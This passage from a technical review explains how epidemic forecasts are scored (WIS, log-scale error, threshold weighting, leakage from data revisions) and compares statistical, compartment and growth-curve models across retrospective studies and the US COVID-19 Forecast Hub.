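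The factor of 40 makes the score *proper*, meaning that forecasters can expect their best result by reporting what they really believe. Raising the upper limit by one case always worsens the score by 1 point, but improves it by 40 if the outcome is above the limit. Raising it therefore improves the expected score only while the chance of such an outcome is more than 1 in 40, or 2.5%, which is exactly the chance that a 95% interval should leave above its upper limit.

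The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the error of the median $m$ with the scores of $K$ intervals. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, define it as

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

*EpiFlow* (2026) calls the weighted interval score (WIS) the de facto standard for evaluating probabilistic epidemic forecasts. WIS is measured in cases, lower scores are better, and it equals the absolute error when a forecast has no spread. The US hub's case forecasts had 50%, 80% and 95% intervals. With only the median and the 95% interval, the model in the example has a WIS of 473 and the baseline has 300. Nearly all of the model's score comes from underprediction, and the width of its interval contributes only 7. If the department had reported 1,100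 cases instead, the model would have scored 40 and the baseline 133. WIS therefore rewards narrow intervals when they contain the reported count, but a flat baseline with a wide interval can score better than a model with a narrow interval that predicts the right direction but the wrong size of change.

An older alternative is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome. It can rank forecasts differently from WIS when they miss badly, as many do at turning points. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts for an outcome of 190, one with a mean of 60 and a wide spread, the other with a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The first has a slightly better logarithmic score because its longer tail gives 190 a slightly higher probability. The second has a better WIS (88 against 104, where lower is better) because it is closer to the outcome. Bracher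 and colleagues say the closer forecast is arguably more useful for planning hospital beds, but they accept that the logarithmic score may suit cases where a single misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

### Relative WIS

WIS tends to rise with the number of cases, so a score of 473 may be poor in a small city and excellent in a large state. Dividing a model's WIS by the baseline's gives its relative WIS, which is easier to compare across places. In the example, the relative WIS is 473/300 = 1.58, and anything above 1 is worse than the baseline. The hub's baseline takes its uncertainty from past changes in the counts, which makes its intervals wide. Lopez and colleagues give these wide intervals as the only reason the baseline beat most teams when cases were rising or falling.

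Teams also skip weeks, and a team that submitted nothing during a large winter wave would have a misleadingly low average. Hubs therefore compare models in pairs, using only the forecasts that both made. As *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* sets it out, the relative score of model $i$ among $M$ models is the geometric mean of its ratios:

$$\theta_i = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\text{mean WIS of model } i}{\text{mean WIS of model } j}\right)^{1/M}.$$

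Dividing every $\theta_i$ by the baseline's value then sets the baseline to 1. A model can't improve the resulting score by skipping weeks that were hard for every model, but it can still improve it by skipping weeks in which it would have done worse than the other models.

Relative scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same baseline and similar data. For example, *EpiFlow* uses ARIMA as its baseline, so a relative WIS of 0.9 there does not mean the same as 0.9 against a forecast that repeats the last count.

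### Errors on the log scale

An average of errors in cases depends mostly on the weeks around the peak, when counts are highest. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, recommend also taking logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring them, so that the score reflects proportional error. If the forecast grows at an average rate $\hat{r}$ over $t$ weeks and actual cases grow at rate $r$, then

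$$|\ln \hat{y} - \ln y| = t\,|\hat{r} - r|.$$

The error on the log scale is therefore the error in the growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast. When error is measured in number of cases, the same size of error in the growth rate produces a larger error if the forecast is too high than if it is too low. If the outcome is 1,600 cases, forecasts of 800 and 3,200 are both wrong by a factor of two, but the first is off by 800 cases and the second by 1,600.

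The choice of scale can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A predicts the first doubling but overshoots the peak, like the earlier renewal forecast that predicted 20,000 cases for a week that had 12,000. Model B misses the first doubling but predicts the peak exactly.

| | Week 2 (200 reported) | Week 10 (12,000 reported) | Mean absolute error | Mean error on log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
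| Model A | 200 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 0.26 |
| Model B | 100 | 12,000 | 50 | 0.35 |

Measured in cases, model A is 80 times worse than model B. On the log scale it is better.

Bosse and colleagues found the same effect in forecasts for 32 European countries from March 2021 to December 2022. Missing a peak contributed a lot to scores in cases but less to scores on the log scale, while missing an upswing from a low level contributed more on the log scale. The seven models ranked mostly the same on both scales for any single forecast, but their ranking by average score changed considerably. One model that often overshot ranked higher on the log scale. The baseline ranked lower because its intervals often reached close to zero, which made them very wide in proportional terms. The hub's ensemble, which combines the individual teams' forecasts, ranked first on both scales.

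This method is weak for small counts. Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every value to allow for zeros, and a different constant would change how much low counts affect the score. Taking the logarithm of the finished score instead of the counts gives an improper score that favours overconfident forecasts. Lopez and colleagues used the logarithm of WIS to compare phases, so their comparison may slightly favour narrow intervals.

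Bracher and colleagues prefer to score forecasts in numbers of cases or deaths because they think large errors should count for more. They argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is worse than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, although the proportional error is the same. This argument suits someone planning hospital capacity at the peak. But someone who needs to know whether a wave is starting should care about the first doubling, and errors in forecasting it barely affect an average measured in cases. A study of turning points should report scores on both the absolute and proportional scales.

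### Scoring the turn itself

A forecaster can also predict the peak directly. Errors in its timing are measured in weeks, and errors in its height are measured in cases. If the forecast gives a probability for each possible peak week, an evaluator can use the logarithmic score. FluSight, CDC's influenza forecasting challenge, has assessed forecasts of the timing and strength of seasonal peaks. Bracher and colleagues note that the definition of a peak is less obvious for a new disease, because no season marks where one wave ends. They suggest forecasting the highest weekly count within a moving window, such as the next eight weeks.

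Weekly forecasts do not give the height of the peak. Suppose three curves are equally likely. They peak at 3,000 cases in weeks 8, 9 and 10 respectively, and each has 1,500 cases in the other two weeks. The median forecast is then 1,500 for each of those weeks, even though a peak of 3,000 is certain. A forecaster who wants to predict peak height therefore has to keep whole simulated curves and take the maximum of each.

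At the start of a wave, it is natural to score the forecast probability of a sharp rise. Banholzer and colleagues define a "hotspot" as a weekly increase of at least 25% and estimate its probability as the share of a model's simulated futures that contain such a rise. They score these probabilities with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen hotspot week got a higher probability than a randomly chosen other week. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

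Their test left out weeks with fewer than 70 new cases per 100,000 people, which removed 35% of the data. In a city of one million, that cutoff is 700 cases a week, so the first three weeks of the department's outbreak would not count. The test therefore measures how well models predict surges in an epidemic that is already large, and is weaker evidence of how well they detect a new wave. The AUC also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are realistic. A model that gives 2% to every hotspot week and 1% to every other week gets a perfect AUC. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), penalises unrealistic probabilities. For a rise that happened, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 and a forecast of 2% scores 0.96.

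Lopez and colleagues used a simpler test of direction, counting a forecast as "increasing" only if its whole 50% interval lay above the last count. If the last count was 800, a forecast of 1,000 with a 50% interval of 750 to 1,300 would therefore count as "stable or uncertain", even though its central estimate is a 25% rise.

### Whose phase counts

Many studies report accuracy separately for growth, peak and decline, but they identify these phases in different ways. Lopez and colleagues used estimates of the reproduction number, and Banholzer and colleagues labelled the phases by hand. *Real-time COVID-19 hospital admissions forecasting with leading indicators and ensemble methods* (2023) used the ratio of each count to the one seven days earlier. That ratio needs no later data, but a single noisy count can change it.

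A forecast also has two dates, the week it is made and the week it is for. Suppose the department makes a four-week forecast at the end of week 8, cases peak in week 10, and the forecast for week 12 is much too high. Lopez and colleagues would count this as an error in the decreasing phase, because they classify forecasts by the week being forecast. Karami and colleagues describe their tests by the phase in which the forecast begins, so they would count the same error under growth. Two studies could therefore report the same missed peak differently, one as poor performance in decline and the other as poor performance in late growth.

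The phase at the start of the forecast is more useful for choosing a model, because the forecaster has at least some idea of it at the time. The phase of the week being forecast shows which conditions produced the errors, but nobody knows it in advance. Forecasts that begin in one phase and end in another are the most informative for testing whether a model can predict a turn.

### The forecaster's dilemma

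Judging forecasters only on the dramatic weeks, when forecasts matter most, makes good forecasts look bad because those weeks are selected by their outcome. Suppose that, after four weeks like the department's, cases double to 1,600 half of the time and stay at 800 the other half, and forecasters cannot tell from the data which will happen. The best forecast of the mean is 1,200. This forecast is 400 cases too low in every outbreak that keeps growing, so an evaluator who looks only at those outbreaks will conclude that it is biased and that always predicting a doubling is perfect.

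Scoring forecasts only on the highest outcomes can favor a forecaster who exaggerates, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma. They demonstrate it with 10,000 simulated outcomes that have a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster makes the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all outcomes, the mean absolute error is 0.64 for the first forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist has the lower error, 1.16 compared with 1.35. Scores that assess the whole forecast distribution show the same reversal. The problem disappears when outcomes are easy to predict, so it is likely to be worst at the start of a wave, when the data contain little information about what comes next.

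Giving dramatic weeks more weight has the same effect as selecting them. *Early warning of Mpox outbreaks in U.S. jurisdictions* (2026) multiplies each error by the size of that week's observed rise, so weeks without a rise do not affect the score. Emphasizing rises is reasonable, since public health action is often most urgent when cases are rising, but Lerch and colleagues explain that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. Forecasters can then improve their expected score by exaggerating the chance of a rise.

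One solution is to group forecasts by predicted count. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends, for example, collecting all the forecasts of about 1,200 and checking whether the outcomes average about 1,200. Another is a threshold-weighted score. For each possible count, the continuous ranked probability score, which WIS approximates, compares the forecast probability of staying at or below that count with what happened. An evaluator can restrict the comparison to counts above, say, 1,000 while still scoring every week, so that false alarms are penalized. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist again scores far worse under this method, at 0.575 against 0.018.

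Scoring forecasts separately by phase carries some of the same risk, because the outcome helps determine the phase. A model that always forecasts too many cases will look good in the increasing phase and bad in the decreasing phase, so a good result in one phase is hard to interpret without the result from the other.

### Leakage from revised data

Researchers often test models on the final case counts from past epidemics, but forecasters at the time had only the first reported counts. Suppose cases double to 800 in week 4, and a health department initially reports 1,100 for week 5, then raises the number to 1,600 as late reports arrive. A forecaster working at the end of week 5 sees growth slow from 100% to 38%. A model tested a year later is given the revised count, which shows cases doubling again and makes week 6 much easier to predict.

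Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, measured how much data revisions can affect the scores of retrospective forecasts. They re-examined a study in *Nature* by Aygün and colleagues, who had used an AI system to write software that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024–25 season. The software's mean WIS was 25.9, compared with 29.1 for the CDC hub's ensemble, an improvement of 11%. But the ensemble's forecasts used the data available each week, while the AI-written model used the final data.

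Bracher and Funk divided the 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much the last available count later changed:

| Later change in the last count | Up to 1% | 1–5% | 5–10% | 10–25% | Over 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of state-weeks | 20% | 21% | 20% | 22% | 18% |
| WIS relative to the ensemble | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

The two models were equally accurate where revisions barely changed the data, but the AI-written model appeared to be 31% better where they changed the last count by more than a quarter. The nine largest revisions account for 20% of the total difference in WIS. Forecasts dated 28 December 2024, when holidays made the data especially unreliable, account for 28%.

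Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains almost all of the improvement. Their evidence is strong but indirect, because they compared groups of existing forecasts and did not rerun the model on the original data. Given the gains of 5% to 10% in the middle columns, a small real improvement is still possible. A revised version of the system later did well in real time, so the finding is mainly a criticism of the test.

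The same caution applies to other retrospective studies. Karami and colleagues used finalized counts, and Banholzer and colleagues used counts as of January 2022, up to almost two years after the events. All the models within each study had the same data, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing them with forecasts issued in real time. But final data probably give the most help to models that depend heavily on the last count, and the errors are likely to be smaller than they would have been at the time. Bracher and Funk recommend testing new methods on future data, or at least reconstructing the counts that were available on each forecast date.

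## Tests of the three families on the same data

The fairest way to compare model families is to give every model the same counts and have it forecast the same days. Four studies do this for at least two of the three families. None used the counts as first reported, so every model had cleaner data than a forecaster gets in real time. Time-series models usually did at least as well as transmission models in forecasts up to two weeks ahead. Growth curves came last in one study and first in another, probably in large part because the studies started the cumulative count at different points in the epidemic.

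### Three waves in the United States

Karami and colleagues tested ten models on daily US cases from the waves of summer 2020, winter 2020–21 and summer 2021. They fitted each model to ten days of data to forecast 5 and 10 days ahead, and to a longer period that grew from 30 to 80 days to forecast 10 and 30 days ahead. This gives 12 settings across the three waves, and each score is an average over six forecast dates.

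Simple exponential smoothing, which forecasts the same level for every future day, had the lowest average WIS of the ten models, at 25,152. SEIR scored 26,412, about the same as the baseline, which repeats the last count and scored 26,450. SIR scored 27,412 and ARIMA 29,963. The growth curves scored much worse, with 49,891 for Gompertz, 56,579 for Richards and 66,418 for the generalized logistic. Simple exponential smoothing had the lowest WIS in five of the 12 settings, Holt's method in three and ARIMA in one. An adaptive ensemble of all ten models had the lowest in the other three, so no compartment model or growth curve was best in any setting.

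The summer 2021 wave strongly influences these averages because it accounts for more than half of the total WIS of both SEIR and exponential smoothing. To give the three waves equal weight, the table below shows each model's score divided by the baseline's score in the same setting, averaged over the waves with a geometric mean. A value below 1 is better than the baseline.

| Model | 10 days of data, 5 days ahead | 10 days of data, 10 days ahead | 30–80 days of data, 10 days ahead | 30–80 days of data, 30 days ahead |
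|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 0.79 | 0.90 | 1.04 | 1.17 |
| Holt's method | 1.24 | 1.50 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| ARIMA(1,1,0) | 1.04 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 1.38 |
| SEIR | 0.98 | 1.13 | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| SIR | 1.02 | 1.21 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Gompertz | 2.15 | 2.84 | 1.48 | 1.55 |

Exponential smoothing did best with short data series and short horizons, and much of its advantage probably comes from noise in the daily counts. None of the ten models includes a weekday pattern. If the last count is from a Sunday with few reported cases, the baseline repeats that low number for the whole forecast, while exponential smoothing can average it with the days before. The advantage was largest in summer 2021, when daily counts varied most and the relative WIS of exponential smoothing five days ahead was 0.70. A health department that forecasts weekly totals would gain less from smoothing. Its prediction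 intervals covered only 53% of outcomes, compared with 74% for the baseline and for ARIMA and 72% for SEIR.

With more data, Holt's method went from 1.50 to 0.84 at the 10-day horizon. It extends a trend, and a trend estimated from ten noisy days can be badly wrong. ARIMA did poorly at the 30-day horizon. The version Karami and colleagues used includes a constant, so its forecasts settle into a straight-line trend that can continue past a peak. Plain exponential growth was even worse at that horizon. In the winter wave, its 95% intervals for daily cases were 1.6 million cases wide on average.

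The compartment models also needed more than ten days of data. With short data windows, a time-series model was the best single model in every setting. With longer windows, SIR was the best single model for 10-day forecasts of the first wave, and SEIR was the best for 30-day forecasts of the second, although the baseline beat SEIR in that case.

Karami and colleagues repeated the comparison for Alabama, and the pattern was stronger. A compartment model was the best single model in four of the six settings with longer data series and in none of the six with short ones. For 30-day forecasts in the third wave, SEIR had the lowest WIS of all 19 methods, including the ensembles. It scored 852, compared with 921 for Gompertz, 1,192 for the baseline and 1,660 for ARIMA. Even the generalized logistic, the worst model nationally, beat every time-series model in that setting. One possible reason is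 that the national curve combines local waves that peak at different times, while a single state's curve is closer to the single outbreak that an SIR model or a growth curve describes.

Both compartment models started each wave with nearly everyone susceptible, even in July 2021, when vaccination and earlier infections had left many Americans immune. The SEIR model still beat the baseline in all four national settings for that wave. A wrong susceptible share seems to do limited harm to forecasts over a few weeks, perhaps because they depend mainly on the growth rate.

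### Why the growth curves failed

The growth curves probably did poorly largely because of how Karami and colleagues set them up. They started each curve's cumulative total at the first daily count in the data, even when the epidemic was months old. Suppose the health department's outbreak settles at 800 cases a week, and a forecaster starts a new running total there. The weekly totals are 800, 1,600, 2,400, 3,200 and 4,000, which is growth of 100%, then 50%, 33% and 25%. Incidence is flat, but a logistic curve can match the total's slowing growth only by predicting that the wave is about to end.

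During the winter wave, the United States reported roughly 200,000 cases a day. The generalized logistic, fitted to ten days of data, had a root mean squared error of 146,000 cases a day at the 10-day horizon, and its 95% intervals covered 8% of outcomes. This curve could have matched a flat count with $p$ near zero and $K$ very high, but that clearly didn't happen in most fits. The Gompertz curve did better than the other two in all 12 national settings. With longer data from the first wave, it came within 1% of the best single model at 30 days.

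These results are therefore weak evidence against using growth curves in a new outbreak, where the cumulative count does start near zero, but better evidence against restarting one in the middle of an epidemic. A forecaster who has to restart one could add a constant background level of cases to the curve or use one of the sub-epidemic models described earlier.

The study provides little information about accuracy near turning points. The six forecast dates in each setting fall in different parts of the wave. Karami and colleagues plot the individual forecasts, but their published scores are averages over all six dates, so a model that did well during growth and badly at the peak could score the same as one that did the opposite.

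### 324 simulated epidemics

Three waves in one country are also a small sample. In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2025) simulated 324 COVID-like epidemics in a population of one million, using CovaSim, a program that follows individual people. They varied how long people spent in certain stages of the disease, how many developed symptoms and how many became severely ill. Mobility was either constant, seasonal, changed abruptly by lockdowns, or based on real data from Sweden. Every 20 days in each epidemic, 14 models forecast the number of people in hospital 7 and 14 days ahead, giving 4,860 forecast dates in total.

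The table gives the average rank by WIS for seven of the models, on a scale from 0 (always best) to 1 (always worst).

| Model | 7 days ahead | 14 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Vector autoregression | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| ARIMA(3,0,3) | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Best SIR model with a hospital compartment | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| SEIR with mobility data | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Linear regression on the last 20 days | 0.47 | 0.57 |
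| Exponential curve | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Average of the last 7 days (their baseline) | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The vector autoregression, an autoregressive model in which several series help to predict one another, used hospital patients, infections and mobility. It did best when the epidemic was growing fast. Its average rank among the 14 models was 2.6 on days when $R$ was between 1.2 and 3, and 2.8 when $R$ was 3 or more. When $R$ was between 0.5 and 0.8, its average rank was 6.3, and six other models did better. The SEIR model with mobility data was the best model when $R$ was below 0.5, but seven others beat it when $R$ was between 1.2 and 3.

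The vector autoregression used complete daily infection counts, which most forecasters lack. These counts give early warning of a rise in patients because people enter hospital some time after infection. Béchade and colleagues tested how much this mattered by making the infection and mobility data less frequent. The model's error rose steadily until the data came about every 20 days, then levelled off below the baseline's. The SEIR model did not become less accurate, and they recommend it over the vector autoregression when such data come weekly or less often. ARIMA used only the hospital numbers and still came second at 7 days, so the good result for time-series models does not depend entirely on the extra data.

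Béchade and colleagues also report that all the mechanistic models moved up the ranking between 7 and 14 days, while the autoregressive ones moved down. They interpret this as support for modelling transmission at longer horizons. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because ranks are relative. When linear regression's rank worsens from 0.47 to 0.57, other models must move up even if their forecasts are no better. The seven-day average, which contains no information about transmission, improved by 0.06, more than any mechanistic model. ARIMA's fall still matters for the choice between families, because ARIMA went from clearly ahead of the best SIR model to slightly behind it.

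The simulated data helped the compartment models in some ways. CovaSim simulates transmission, and where Béchade and colleagues fixed a recovery rate, they chose a value consistent with the simulator's average. These advantages make the vector autoregression's lead more convincing. But the number of people in hospital is unusually easy to predict from its past values. If the average stay is 18 days, as some of the SIR models assumed, about two-thirds of today's patients will still be there in a week. Counts of new cases have no such carry-over, and real case counts have reporting delays and weekend dips that the simulation left out.

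The SIR results also fit the earlier discussion of identifiability. The best version fixed the hospital recovery rate and estimated the rate at which infectious people recover. Its average rank by WIS at 14 days was 0.35, compared with a worse 0.46 for the version that estimated both rates. Fixing both gave 0.44, perhaps because a simple SIR model needs some flexibility to approximate a more complicated epidemic.

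The comparison included no logistic, Gompertz or Richards curve. The closest model was an exponential curve, whose 14-day point forecasts ranked level with those of the vector autoregression. The exponential curve ranked much worse by WIS because its intervals were sometimes far too wide.

### Six US states through growth and decline

Banholzer and colleagues compared two renewal-equation programs, EpiEstim and EpiNow2, with three statistical models on real case counts. Every Sunday for a year from March 2020, they used the previous two months of data to forecast the next two weeks. The statistical models were the SARIMA model described earlier, Prophet and a Gaussian process. Prophet is a free forecasting program that, in this study, fitted a trend of straight segments on the log scale, plus a weekday pattern. A Gaussian process assumes that log incidence on two days is more strongly correlated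 the closer together the days are.

The Gaussian process had the lowest error in all six states. SARIMA, EpiEstim and EpiNow2 scored similarly, and Prophet scored worst. In two-week-ahead forecasts, the Gaussian process's lead over SARIMA and EpiEstim was not statistically significant. Models that use knowledge of how infection spreads therefore had no measurable advantage, and models differed about as much within each family as between families.

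Banholzer and colleagues divided each state's epidemic into five phases, from exponential increase through a plateau to exponential decline. The Gaussian process did particularly well in the declining phases because it predicted the peak and the fall sooner than the other models. This is probably because its forecasts return towards a fixed average level as they move away from the data, which means forecasting a fall after a steep rise. The model also tended to forecast too few cases overall, which may partly explain its accuracy in declines. This bias can't have reduced its accuracy much in other phases, since the model had the best overall score.

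The ranking was different for predicting weekly rises of at least 25%. Prophet had the highest AUC both one and two weeks ahead, followed by the Gaussian process and SARIMA, which were ahead of the renewal models. The version of Prophet tested allowed frequent changes in the slope of its trend, which probably helped it pick up recent rises quickly. The same flexibility can produce large errors when a rise is only noise, but the AUC does not penalize those errors or Prophet's narrow intervals. A forecaster could reasonably choose one model from this study for early warning and another for estimating next week's count.

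EpiEstim, SARIMA and Prophet gave intervals that were too narrow, and EpiEstim also tended to forecast too many cases. EpiNow2 and the Gaussian process had good coverage, with slightly too wide intervals. Banholzer and colleagues chose the best version of each model using the same forecasts they then compared, which makes every model look a little better than it would have in practice. The versions differed so little that this probably didn't affect the ranking much.

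The study's result applies to renewal models that project the latest estimate of $R$ forward. The study did not include SIR, SEIR or growth-curve models.

### Thirteen, 106 or 10 million cases

Li, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating short-term forecasting of COVID-19 cases among different epidemiological models*, show how far apart the three families can be on the same data. They fitted six growth curves, an SIR model and ARIMA to daily cases in the 20 countries with the most confirmed cases on 22 August 2020. For the United States, they projected the cumulative total with one model from each family:

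| Model | By the end of 2020 | By the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized Richards curve | 13.1 million | 13.4 million |
| SIR | 106.1 million | 187.3 million |
| ARIMA | 10.0 million | 22.0 million |
| Reported (approximate) | 20 million | 55 million |

The SIR projection for 2020 was about five times too high, the ARIMA forecast was half the reported figure, and the growth-curve forecast was about a third too low. This last forecast was the closest, but it predicted falling incidence months before the largest wave so far.

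Each projection reflects its model's assumption. The growth curve must level off, so it added only 300,000 cases in 2021. ARIMA forecast flat incidence, and its two totals imply about 33,000 cases a day throughout 2021. In the SIR model, the epidemic kept growing until it ran short of susceptible people. Its final total is about 57% of the US population, almost the same share as in the earlier example with an $R_0$ of 1.5. The model also counted only confirmed cases as infections, which left far too many people susceptible and allowed reported cases to climb much higher.

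None of the three models could predict the restrictions, changes in behaviour, vaccines and new variants that shaped the epidemic over the following 16 months. The comparison is a good reason not to use any of them for a projection that long, but it gives little evidence about which is best for forecasting the next week.

Li and colleagues ran a separate test with forecasts only three days ahead. In each country, they began when the total reached 100 cases, fitted the models to the first seven days, and then moved forward through the epidemic. All the models did badly at first, though the growth curves were clearly better than SIR and ARIMA. Later, all did about equally well. Averaged over the whole period, the generalized Richards curve was best in seven countries and the generalized logistic in four. SIR was best only in South Africa, where every model had its worst results. ARIMA was below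 average in all 20 countries.

The late tie probably comes from the error measure, the percentage error in the *cumulative* count. If a country has had 100 cases and reports 30 a day, a model that forecasts half that daily number has an error of 24% after three days. With a million past cases and 10,000 new ones a day, the same mistake gives an error of only 1.5%. The measure can separate good models from bad ones early in an epidemic, but hardly at all later. It also leaves out prediction intervals, so it doesn't penalize a growth curve whose intervals are too narrow.

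### Results by phase and horizon

The next table lists the best family or model in each situation the four studies tested. The phases are only roughly comparable, because Béchade and colleagues defined them by the current $R$ and Banholzer and colleagues labelled them by hand.

| Phase | Up to a week ahead | 10–14 days ahead | 30 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weeks of a new epidemic | Growth curves, for cumulative cases 3 days ahead (Li and colleagues) | Not reported | Not reported |
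| Fast growth | Time series: vector autoregression (Béchade and colleagues); Prophet for detecting sharp rises (Banholzer and colleagues) | The same models | Not reported |
| Decline | SEIR with mobility data if $R$ is below 0.5 (Béchade and colleagues); Gaussian process (Banholzer and colleagues) | The same models | Not reported |
| All phases together | Time series in three studies; growth curves in most countries 3 days ahead (Li and colleagues) | Time series in three studies | Holt's method nationally, level with the baseline; SIR and SEIR in Alabama, slightly ahead of it (Karami and colleagues) |

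The studies disagree most sharply about growth curves. Li and colleagues started their totals near the beginning of each country's epidemic, the situation the curves describe, while Karami and colleagues restarted the total for each window or wave. The fitting methods also differed. Li and colleagues calculated each day's expected new cases from the previous day's reported total, so every forecast began at the correct total, which helps a great deal when forecasting three days ahead. Karami and colleagues fitted one smooth curve through the whole window, which can miss the latest counts by a wide margin.

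ARIMA also has a mixed record. It was below average everywhere in the study by Li and colleagues but came second at 7 days in the simulations. Seven days is very little data for an ARIMA model, and unless it is fitted to the logs of the counts, its forecasts fall behind exponential growth, as the six forecasts from the health department's counts showed. Most forecasts in the simulations used weeks or months of smooth data.

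Béchade and colleagues found that mechanistic models gained on autoregressive ones as the forecast horizon lengthened from 7 to 14 days. The national US data showed a similar pattern when the models had 30 to 80 days of data, with SEIR and ARIMA level at a 10-day horizon and SEIR well ahead at 30 days. With only ten days of data, however, SEIR went from slightly ahead of ARIMA at a 5-day horizon to slightly behind it at 10 days. A model of transmission may therefore be worth the trouble for a forecast of several weeks, provided that there is enough data to fit it.

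The two studies' results for declines conflict less than they appear to in the table, because neither study tested the model that did best in the other. Béchade and colleagues did not test a Gaussian process, and Banholzer and colleagues did not test an SEIR model or use mobility data. The SEIR model also led only on days when $R$ was below 0.5, a very steep decline that real epidemics seldom reach without strict measures.

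## Forecasts made in real time

The researchers in those four comparisons already knew how every wave had ended when they fitted their models. Forecast hubs remove that advantage by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, and their results are less favorable to the models. In the largest evaluation of case forecasts, most teams did worse than a baseline that repeats the last count, and accuracy was lowest while cases were rising or falling. No family of models has clearly outperformed the others in the hubs, although hub data are poorly suited to comparing families.

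### What filing in advance rules out

An analyst who looks back at the health department's outbreak a year later knows that there were 2,300 cases in week 8. Holt's method forecast 2,400 from the first four counts, while the other five time-series forecasts ranged from 800 to 12,800. The analyst could truthfully publish that Holt's method came within 5% four weeks ahead, but a forecaster in week 4 had no good reason to prefer it to the other five. An analyst who knows the outcome can also choose the length of the fitting window, the priors and the test weeks in ways that make a method look more accurate, even without intending to.

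*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* argues that some benefit of hindsight remains even when researchers recreate the noisy, delayed data available at the time. Its organisers deposited their evaluation protocol on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts, so that they could not choose a score afterwards.

Teams forecasting in real time also have to deal with events that are not visible in the finished data set. On 24 November 2020, Poland added 22,000 cases from previous weeks to its record. Only two teams, both based in Poland, allowed for the change in their forecasts.

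Hub comparisons are less controlled than the one by Karami and colleagues, who could give ten models identical counts. Hub teams choose their own data, adjust forecasts by hand, rewrite their models during a wave and skip weeks, so a hub score measures a team's whole process. Readers need that information to decide how far to trust a published forecast, but it is much less helpful for choosing between SIR and ARIMA.

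### The US record, 2020–2021

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting case forecasts in July 2020 for the nation, the states and more than 3,000 counties. By 21 December 2021, 67 teams had submitted about 15 million forecasts. Lopez and colleagues kept the 9.7 million forecasts for one to four weeks ahead from 24 teams that gave full prediction intervals and submitted reasonably regularly. About 9.4 million of these are for counties, and cases in many counties rose and fell together, so the total overstates the amount of independent evidence. The state results come from about 280,000 forecasts.

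Seven of 22 models beat the baseline at the state level, and 11 did so nationally. These counts do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that most case forecasts beat the baseline. Only two models, the hub's ensemble and LNQ-ens1, did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory in the analysis. Most models also performed worse relative to the baseline in smaller places, which makes them less useful to local health departments.

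Nearly all the teams were overconfident. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic level, and one model's 95% intervals contained as few as 23%. As the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, coverage of the 95% intervals fell below half. In November 2020, even the ensemble's coverage for the following week was below half. CDC posted its last case forecasts in December 2021, and the counts in most places fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval at every horizon.

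*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* reaches a similar conclusion from point forecasts alone. Around two-thirds of the models had a larger average percentage error than a forecast of no change, and one-third did worse than a straight-line trend. The study found that no modelling approach, including ensembles, was superior from wave to wave, whereas the two most reliable models in the evaluation by Lopez and colleagues were both ensembles. The error measure may explain part of the disagreement, because percentage error ignores prediction intervals, and an ensemble's wider intervals are one of its main advantages.

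An evaluation of more than twenty models may provide fewer independent tests than it has models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) compared the errors of selected case models in the US hub between July 2020 and December 2022 and found that they fell into three clusters. Within a cluster, the correlation between two models' errors was often above 0.95. When one model missed a turning point, the others in its cluster usually missed it too, and by a similar amount.

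### Better scores at peaks, but forecasts of further growth

To compare phases fairly, Lopez and colleagues fitted a regression for each team that related the logarithm of WIS to the epidemic phase, forecast horizon and number of reported cases. They then calculated each team's expected score in each phase at an average case count and divided it by the baseline's expected score over *all* phases.

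On this measure, most models did better than the baseline's average in peak and nadir weeks and worse in increasing and decreasing weeks. Most teams did worst in the increasing phase. Lopez and colleagues also found that forecasts confidently predicting a rise were most common for peak weeks. It seems odd that teams scored relatively well in those weeks.

This is partly because the test defines "increasing" relative to the last count available when the team made its forecast, which could be from up to four weeks before the week being forecast. In the earlier SIR example, the department's cases reach 8,100 in week 8 and peak at 12,000 in week 10. If a team forecasts 11,000 cases for week 10 at the end of week 8, with a 50% interval of 9,500 to 13,000, the forecast counts as increasing because the whole interval is above 8,100. It is also a good forecast, because cases did keep rising until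 week 10. If the team's curve then continues upwards while cases fall, most of the error occurs in the decreasing phase.

Lopez and colleagues interpret the increasing forecasts for peak weeks as predictions of continued growth instead of a peak. That must be right for some teams, since several forecast too many cases for those weeks. But most teams forecast too few, which suggests that they correctly expected a rise and underestimated its size.

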